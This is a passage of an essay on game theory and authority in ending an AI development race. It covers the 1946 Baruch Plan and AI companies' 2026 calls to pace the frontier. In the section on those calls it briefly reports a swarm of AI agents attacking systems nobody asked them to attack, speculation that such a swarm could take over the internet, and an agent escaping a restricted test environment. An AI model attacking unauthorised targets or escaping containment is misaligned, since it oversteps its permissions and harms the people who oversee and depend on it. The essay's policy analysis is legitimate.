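Suppose *C* is 4 in the simplified example, and each state thinks the other is 50% likely to pause. Both race, because each would pause only if it thought the other was at least 63% likely to do so. If a race-ending actor announces a halt and raises each state's estimate to 70%, both pause. The actor contributes a signal, such as a date and a limit that each state can expect the other to follow, and assurance, such as inspections that would reveal a secret project. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, points out that a treaty here doesn't strictly need enforcement, because neither side wants to cheat once it is sure of the other. This is the two-state version of the ten-laboratory case, and it raises the same doubt about whether a signal gives anyone authority.

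There is a little evidence that a signal can do more than standard theory predicts. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on scenarios that included arms races and other conflicts. Of five ways to help the agents make better joint choices, recommendations from a trusted mediator worked best, ahead of contracts with penalties. But the agents were language models trained, unlike states, to follow instructions.

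In a prisoner's dilemma, the actor has to change the payoffs. When *C* is 1, a state gains 0.2 by racing while its rival pauses. A penalty of more than 0.2 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which each state still needs assurance that the other will pause. A penalty above 0.425 would make pausing better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, both thresholds double. The actor could also make losing less bad. If the loser of a safe race could count on 0.5 instead of nothing, a joint pause would be worth 0.75 to each state and racing alone 0.70, which would create a trust dilemma without any threat of a penalty.

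Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs enough when survival is at stake. They prefer verification, which leaves the payoffs alone but lets each state see whether the other is complying. If they're right, an actor facing a true prisoner's dilemma would need either to make the loser a generous offer or to have enough power to threaten a state's survival. Using that power might be justified, but a state can have good reason to give in to a threat without having a duty to obey, as with the dictator's child.

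The normal justification thesis can nevertheless hold in a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 1, each state gets 0.5 from a joint pause and only 0.275 from a joint race. Both have reason to want the pause, but neither can bring it about alone, so an actor that could do so would help both act on their reasons. But a state that expects its rival to obey can get 0.70 by cheating, and it might fairly ask how treating the halt as binding helps it. The actor has a good answer if cheating would bring a penalty or set off a new race, but not if it has only announced a halt.

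The actor could instead answer that the state has reasons that its payoffs leave out. In these models, *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be for the state that is choosing, but a catastrophe would also kill people in countries that never joined the race. Suppose a state puts *C* at 1.5 but would put it at 6 if it gave proper weight to everyone else. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if we go by its preferences, but in a trust dilemma if we go by what it has reason to do, which is what matters to Raz. The actor's claim to authority would then be stronger than the state's preferences suggest, but the actor would still need penalties to get the state to comply.

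In a deadlock, the actor has nothing to offer that either side wants. Deadlock can't arise in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because the states lose nothing by pausing together. One of them still builds superintelligence, and each is as likely to win as in a joint race, but without the 15% risk. This fairly describes a temporary pause that works perfectly, but not a permanent ban.

The game changes if a permanent ban would leave each state with 0.2 instead of the 0.5 in the simplified example. A value of 0.2 is better than losing the race but much worse than winning it safely.

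| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Temporary pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
| 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma |

So the actor's choice of terms partly determines which game the racers are in. If the actor imposed a permanent ban on two states that would willingly have joined a temporary pause, they could reasonably object that it had created much of the resistance it then had to overcome. The objection also bears on the actor's authority, since a pause might have served the states' reasons better. The actor would need to show that a pause wouldn't have been safe enough.

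*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also compares racing with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the race is a trust dilemma whenever the chance of doom is above a threshold that depends only on how bad doom is compared with winning. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The race is a deadlock only when losing isn't so bad and the chance of doom is very low. For example, if winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and doom −9, the chance of doom has to be below about 2.7%.

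Racers may also see a deadlock because they aren't looking far enough ahead. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round alone is a deadlock, and joint safety can become the better choice only because risk accumulates over many rounds. An actor could help such racers by explaining the danger, but that would be advice rather than a directive.

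### How far to trust the models

The result depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk from racing. In the simplified example, the prisoner's dilemma ends when *C* reaches 2.33. With a 5% risk it would continue until *C* reached 9, and with a 30% risk it would end at 0.67. Roussel and colleagues base their figure on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But these are estimates of the danger from AI, some of which would presumably remain if everyone were careful, and not of the danger that racing adds. If pausing still left a 5% risk and racing carried 15%, the prisoner's dilemma would last until *C* reached 3.75.

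States also act on their beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong. The authors argue that states increasingly see losing control as costly, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that governments set up later. This evidence shows growing concern, but much of that concern may reflect a belief that catastrophe has become more likely, which in their model changes the 15%, not *C*. Some of the policy response has also proved easy to reverse. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

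Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way. If they don't, one sceptic is enough to keep the race going. Suppose one state puts *C* at 5 and the other at 1. The sceptical state will race whatever its rival does. The worried state would prefer a joint pause, but it will race too if it knows the sceptic's view. To outsiders, both would look equally determined. A signal would be useless until the sceptic's views or incentives had changed. After that, the worried state would only need to be told of the change.

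Most of the models have two racers, and adding more usually makes things worse. With *n* equal states in the simplified example, a joint pause gives each only a 1/*n* chance of winning, while a state that races alone still always wins. The prisoner's dilemma then lasts until *C* reaches 3.4 with three states, 4.3 with five and 5 with ten. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among competing firms and finds that having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, the firms race even though each can expect to be worse off for achieving AGI, which gives them a strong reason to want somebody to stop them.

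A state isn't really a single player either. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American government also has to win elections every four years, so it might reject a pause that was clearly in the country's long-term interest. This could be an advantage for an actor that claims authority because it helps states act on their reasons, since governments often bind themselves by treaty partly because they don't trust their successors. But the actor might also have to convince a government whose reasons for racing have little to do with superintelligence.

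Real inspections would also be more complicated than a single probability *q* can capture. Katzke and Futerman discuss a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is complying, but the more they see, the more they may learn about its other weapons. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspections for superintelligence, because a project to build it would currently need huge data centres that satellites could spot and that would be distinct from most civilian uses of AI. They admit this could change if developers learned to train such systems on smaller or scattered hardware.

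What the inspectors disclose also matters. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, secrecy makes pacing harder at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, information about the race can make disaster more likely. These findings can both hold, since a state would be reassured to learn that its rival had kept to the halt but could have a reason to hurry if it learned that the rival was only a month behind. An ideal inspector would tell each state whether the other was complying, but not how far it had got. The inspector would need to know much more than it disclosed, so a state would have good reason to object if the inspector worked for its rival.

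## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an offer to end an arms race

The Soviet Union objected to inspectors on these grounds in 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if an international body took control of atomic energy everywhere. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought such a body would probably be American in practice. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about AI, because influential people in a state with a monopoly on a decisive technology seriously considered giving it up.

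### Two plans

The American offer grew out of a March 1946 State Department report drafted by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. They thought inspections wouldn't be enough if countries still ran their own dangerous plants, so they wanted an international authority to run them. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch toughened the report's terms and left more of the industry in private hands.

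In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that threatened world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Nobody else could work on atomic explosives. This would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant that the Authority didn't run would be illegal, whatever its owners said it was for. Raz thinks authorities are useful partly because they can draw sharp lines like this.

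Baruch also wanted quick and certain punishment for countries that broke the atomic rules. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto sanctions, and he proposed that none of them be allowed to use the veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order.

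| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Go after control is working | Go within three months |
| Inspection | The Authority inspects as part of its work | A committee works out methods of control |
| Punishment of violators | No great power can veto it | Countries pass their own laws, and the veto remains |

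That evening the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had spoken in support of Baruch. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing his proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it was never adopted. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on bombs during the talks. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb four years later.

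### An agreed destination and a disputed order

By November 1946 the American and Soviet governments were both publicly saying that they ultimately wanted a world with inspectors and without national atomic weapons. In July Gromyko had said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. But in the autumn Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies.

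Each side's proposed order of steps left the other exposed, so they weren't just choosing between two ways to reach an outcome they both wanted. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans didn't know how far its research had got, and they didn't know how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what they wanted and then abandoned the process. They could also have used the information to bomb Soviet plants. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans might have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was still building its own.

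The premise that the race-ending actor supplies a salient halt is at best half true here. Baruch's proposal was conspicuous, and most of the commission backed it. But a racer also needs to expect its rival to follow the halt, and the plan gave the Soviet Union little reason to expect that of the United States. The United States could make the offer because it had a monopoly on atomic weapons, but that monopoly also made the exchange lopsided. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two equally powerful states would have found it easier to identify a symmetrical bargain.

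Smaller steps might have helped. In December 1945 the State Department had presented a plan in Moscow under which countries could begin one stage before finishing the previous one, so the two sides could perhaps have moved together. Albert Einstein, in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), thought the United States was wrong to insist that others accept its terms for control before it would renounce using the bomb. Promising not to use the bomb would have been a smaller concession than destroying it, but it would also have reassured the Soviet Union less. Some steps are hard to divide, such as showing a rival where your uranium is, because you can't take the information back.

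Baruch put most emphasis on removing the veto. Several American critics thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. But the veto matters more to the question of authority. Finnis's farmer obeys laws he voted against partly because he expects the other side to obey when he wins. The Soviet Union had just lost by ten votes to none and could expect to go on losing. Without a veto, it would have been promising to accept decisions that its rivals' friends would nearly always make. With a veto, though, it could have signed the ban, broken it and blocked the punishment. Gromyko complained that the Americans were treating the great powers as the most likely violators, but those powers were also the countries most able to build bombs.

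### Why the Soviet Union refused

In the UN's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko gives his government's objections that the American plan would prolong an American monopoly and postpone the ban indefinitely, and that some people wanted to keep producing bombs to put pressure on other countries. One would expect these complaints from a state that wanted international control but didn't trust the United States, or from one that had already decided to build a bomb and wanted a respectable reason for refusing.

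An example with invented numbers shows why a refusal alone can't reveal whether a state opposes international control or only distrusts its rival. Suppose that working control is worth 10 to a state and having no agreement is worth 0. If the state reveals its secret sites and its rival then backs out, it loses 8. It should accept only if it is more than 44% confident that the rival will see the plan through. At 40% it refuses, although it would much rather have control than an arms race. Now suppose that working control is worth −5 to another state, because it would rather have its own bomb. That state refuses however much it trusts its rival, and it can publicly give the same reasons as the first.

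A better offer might show whether a state was refusing out of distrust or because it wanted a bomb. If new terms cut the loss from 8 to 4, the distrustful state would accept at 40% confidence, but the state that wanted a bomb would still refuse. The Americans never tried this. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the best the United States could offer and preferred no deal to a weaker one.

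The secret Soviet bomb programme looks like better evidence, but a state that merely distrusted the Americans would also have wanted one. The Americans also kept making bombs during the negotiations, which alone doesn't prove they were insincere.

Private records are more useful, because governments have less reason to posture in them. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, discusses telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the position for this, and suggested adding inspection bodies. This looks more like an attempt to strengthen the Soviet side of the debate than a change of heart. Holloway finds that both men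 followed the talks closely, but says this doesn't show that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin wouldn't have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up his. The first remark suggests that Stalin wanted a bomb in any case, and the second that he didn't believe the American offer. Both could be true, in which case more trust wouldn't have been enough to stop him from building one.

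Most of the historical work that Zaidi and Dafoe draw on suggests that Stalin was fully committed to the bomb, opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union and doesn't seem to have feared an arms race. They judge the plan's failure to be "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. They also warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The evidence suggests that Stalin wanted a bomb for at least as long as the United States could make one, but nobody can say with much confidence what he would have done if he had been sure that the Americans would disarm.

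### Whether the Americans wanted their own plan

It's just as hard to tell what the Americans wanted. Truman was interested in international control in early 1946 but had lost interest by the middle of the year, around when Baruch presented the plan. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, American forces were demobilising quickly while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe, and the United States wouldn't surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. To Americans who thought only the bomb protected Europe, even a perfectly kept ban could have been worse than an arms race in which the United States stayed ahead. The government offering to end the race may therefore have included many people who were in a deadlock, meaning that they preferred the race to a ban.

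Some of the Americans were badly mistaken about how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to catch up. He was counting on an effort to buy up the world's good uranium, and because that effort was secret, others found his estimate hard to challenge. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. For Raz, reasons depend on the facts, so the Americans had more reason to bargain than many of them believed. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons in the world, which supports the premise that both sides had reason to stop together. But it doesn't follow that either had reason to accept the particular terms its rival offered.

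### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. In *The Atomic Bomb*, which he was writing when he heard about Nagasaki, Russell (1945) began by proposing an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. He feared this was utopian. A possibility he found less desirable was for the Americans to insist that every country disarm except the United States and its close military allies. He thought they could enforce this with one or two short wars if necessary.

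Russell later connected the threat to international control. In a speech quoted in Perkins (1994), *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, he said that if the rest of the world insisted on control of atomic energy to the point of war, the Soviet government would very probably give way. Perkins calls this a conditional form of preventive war, and less warlike than critics have claimed, because Russell expected the threat to work. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that it was preventive war at all and thinks Russell was proposing a threat meant to prevent a war. But in a private letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that he didn't think the Russians would yield without war, which doesn't fit easily with either description.

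If the threat had worked and Stalin had signed, he would have been acting under threat, like Raz when he took his military oath, so his signature wouldn't have been much of a basis for authority. The Soviet Union would have had an excellent reason to comply, but only the kind people have to obey the dictator's child.

The settlement might have gained authority later if the Americans had handed over their bombs and, ten years on, the Authority had been inspecting American plants as strictly as Soviet ones. If the Soviet Union had also been much safer than it would have been in an arms race, the Authority could have met Raz's test. Finnis could have accepted its authority too, despite its origins. But that authority would have belonged to the international body, not to the government that made the threat.

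Russell's proposal of August 1945 is harder to defend, because the United States would have kept its bombs while its rivals disarmed. Russell soon set conditions for a justified war, including that the resulting world government be democratic. But even a democratic government might not have reassured the Soviet Union, which could expect to be in the minority.

It's also doubtful that the threat would have worked. In 1947 the United States had fewer than twenty atomic bombs, and Zaidi and Dafoe think a war would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of Europe lasting at least a year. Blitz faults Russell for not engaging with the American diplomat George Kennan, who warned that tactless threats could leave the Soviet government unable to back down without losing face, even when backing down was sensible. Einstein proposed inviting the Russians to join a world government and, if they refused,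 starting it without them in the hope that they would join later. Blitz objects that this would have left the main obstacle in place. But the new body would have governed only states that had chosen to join, so its authority would not have rested on consent given under threat.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over superintelligent AI may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, the approach the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took to nuclear technology. That may be right, but the failure of one plan is weak evidence for it. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, a single large shock could have changed the outcome in 1946, so it's safer to learn from how the participants reasoned than from the result.

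They also list many differences between the two technologies. Complex AI systems would be harder to keep from going wrong than atomic bombs are. Stalin could expect a Soviet bomb to make the Soviet Union safer, whereas a state that built superintelligence might lose control of it. If states understood this, they would have a stronger reason to stop than Stalin had. But the danger from AI is harder to see in advance, whereas the destruction of Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do.

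Coming second may also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, so the Soviet Union could get the bomb four years late without a lasting disadvantage. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. If there is none, a state that stopped developing AI while a rival secretly continued might never catch up, so it would demand much stronger assurances than either side got in 1946.

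These assurances would probably be harder to give for AI. The Authority could have started with uranium mines, but AI has many ordinary uses, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect its supply chain to be harder to control without disrupting industry. Governments ran the early atomic programmes, so a treaty between them could have covered nearly everyone who could build a bomb. But private companies do most AI development, so a government that signed a halt would still have to get its own companies to stop.

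## AI companies' calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said publicly that AI development had to slow down and that no company could slow it alone. If they meant it, their statements are the best current evidence for the argument's first two premises, that the racers have reason to stop together and that they can't do so without help. But the leaders asked for quite different things, and the person who wrote the most detailed plan opposes a general pause.

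### What they asked for

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. By early August, the software developer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324 and listed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, among the signatories. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political means of controlling how fast automated AI development advances. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no single company or country can slow things down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the request but pointed out that they were asking for ways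 to coordinate later, not a change of pace now. Signing the letter is therefore consistent with continuing to work at full speed.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

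Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and said OpenAI would do the same. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

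On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier in general. The speed limit would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

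Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't.

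| Call | What it would slow | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | The US government, with other countries |
| Amodei, September | Improvement in models' capabilities, without stopping training | Companies first, then governments |
| Amodei, November | Mainly the use of each new model to build the next | Legislators |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Progress past an agreed level of capability, until safeguards are ready | AI companies, by agreement |

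The November proposals would count as halts in the broad sense of a limit on AI development. Neither would end the race for good.

### The dispute over a yardstick

Companies that agree to a limit still need to know when they have reached it. A week before the Altman and Brockman statement, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token, or small piece of text, a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. If the probability were always one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Researchers usually use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

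Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction, and he expects more of them when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers commit not to cross a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

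A common limit on loss per token would have the advantage of being clear, but the companies' numbers aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 30. If one splits the passage into 30 tokens and the other into 40, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75. A rule against going below 0.8 would stop only the second company. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this.

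Other objections are harder to meet. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that the loss reflects only the first stage of training, not the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A summary on the Japanese site oaoage, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of his figures. The capability index in the right-hand column combines the results of many tests.

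| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also thinks companies could change the measured loss by changing how they trained or tested their models. And a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous.

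It would also be hard to decide how far below the best existing model's loss to set the limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Negotiators who had set the limit 0.05 below the best existing model's loss would have expected companies to take more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but at the new rate it would take about four months.

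Anthropic has proposed different measures. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These measures fit Amodei's speed limit better than perplexity does, because his main worry is AI building AI. But a company that relied heavily on automated research would presumably prefer OpenAI's measure, and one whose models already had a very low loss would prefer Anthropic's. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman has explained to his staff three proposals that the industry has discussed.

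### Agreeing on a rule that isn't everyone's favourite

The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that a public rule can coordinate people even when they want different outcomes. For example, two drivers may reach a junction at the same moment, each wanting to go first but preferring to wait rather than crash. If one driver has a give-way sign, each can expect the other to go by it, so the driver with the sign does better by waiting, even with no police nearby. The sign creates what Schelling called a focal point, a solution that stands out.

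The dispute over yardsticks could work the same way. Suppose one company prefers a limit on perplexity and another prefers a waiting period. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both adopt its favourite, 2 if both adopt the other's and 0 if they adopt different rules. If each thinks the other equally likely to choose either rule, it expects 1.5 from its favourite and 1 from the alternative, so both insist on their favourites and get nothing. But the company that prefers the perplexity limit should switch if it is more than 60% confident that the other will adopt the waiting period. An announcement by a respected public body that the waiting period is the rule could be enough to make it switch.

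When OpenAI announces one yardstick and Anthropic another, neither stands out. An announcement that did stand out wouldn't need to come from anyone with a right to be obeyed. McAdams and Janice Nadler ran an experiment with a game like the drivers' problem and found that a message picking out one result made players more likely to reach it, even when they could see that a random device had chosen the message. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than the random one only when that participant had earned the role on merit. So the companies might coordinate more reliably on a rule from a body they respected, but they could also coordinate to some extent on a rule chosen by a coin toss, which they would have no duty to obey.

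McAdams also assumes that the parties prefer the less attractive rule to no rule. Suppose each company would get a payoff of 3 from its favourite rule, 2 from the other company's favourite and 2.5 from racing. Both could truthfully say that they wanted a joint slowdown, but each would reject the one the other preferred. Even if they chose the same rule, each would need some assurance that the other was following it, as in a trust dilemma.

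### Who could supply the rule

The companies have coordinated a little by themselves. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators, and Anthropic published its loss curve after OpenAI did. But Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He presumably means competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. A government could help just by letting the companies make an agreement. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't give the government authority over the terms, because allowing companies to agree isn't the same as directing them.

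The US government showed in June that it could do much more than this. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release, according to Fortune (2026).

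Anthropic may well have had a duty to obey the June order, for the reasons Finnis gives in the farmer's case. But an order to one developer doesn't assure it that the others will stop, and a rival could use the interruption to win its customers. In principle, stopping one developer can help the others to stop. When the ten laboratories were each 70% likely to stop, each had about a 4% chance that the other nine would all do so, just short of the 5% needed. If everyone knew that an order had permanently stopped one of them, each remaining laboratory would need only eight others to cooperate, and the chance would rise to about 5.8%. The June order couldn't have had this effect because it lasted less than three weeks and applied to the use of finished models, so Anthropic could presumably keep working on the next one.

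Precedent can make a solution salient, so the treatment of GPT-5.6 might have been the start of a general rule. But developers can't coordinate on a threshold they haven't seen, and in November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on a public text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories committed to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes it as morally binding. If it is, that is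 because the companies made a promise, which doesn't by itself give the president a right to add terms later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Unlike the June order, the accord applied to several developers at once, but it included no request that any of them slow down.

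Amodei now wants Congress to pass legislation, which could be public, apply to every American developer and carry penalties. Each company could then count on its American rivals to meet at least the federal minimum. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports a passage in which Amodei would let states adopt stricter rules in most areas.

But Congress can't bind Chinese developers. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks very small. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that the slowdown would probably have to be international. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal.

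In November Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

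These statements are encouraging because both governments say they want human control, so they have at least begun to recognise a common problem. But neither named a limit, a date or an inspector. Even a firm agreement on military decisions would restrict only how the two countries used AI, so they could keep to it while racing to build more powerful systems.

Amodei's plan might be difficult for China to accept. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while it seeks an agreement, and he says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without giving up the American lead. These terms make the plan easier for the US government to accept, but in 1946 the Soviet Union also received an offer from the country that was ahead, and objected that it would prolong the American nuclear monopoly.

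### How much the statements prove

A company risks little by saying that it would slow down if everyone else did. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could say so sincerely, because it prefers a joint stop to a joint race, and still plan to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that can't risk slowing down alone, but companies in a trust dilemma can't risk it either. Even a company that preferred the race might make the offer if it was confident that someone else would refuse.

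A company's actions are better evidence of what it wants when it has to give up more to take them. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to want a slowdown or only to want to look responsible. If a company that wanted a slowdown would sign a public call 90% of the time, and one that only wanted to look responsible would sign 60% of the time, a signature should raise the observer's confidence that the company wants a slowdown from 50% to 60%. But if the first kind of company would delay an important model 60% of the time, and the second kind 10% of the time, a delay should raise that confidence from 50% to about 86%.

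Both companies have taken steps that appear to set them back. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on improving future ones. It also delayed its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh's *Pacing 2.0* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training.

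The cost to Anthropic is hard to judge, though. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. Amodei says that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, and that rivals then copy these practices. This "race to the top" may improve safety, but if it works as he describes, a company that cared only about profit would have some reason to adopt the same practices.

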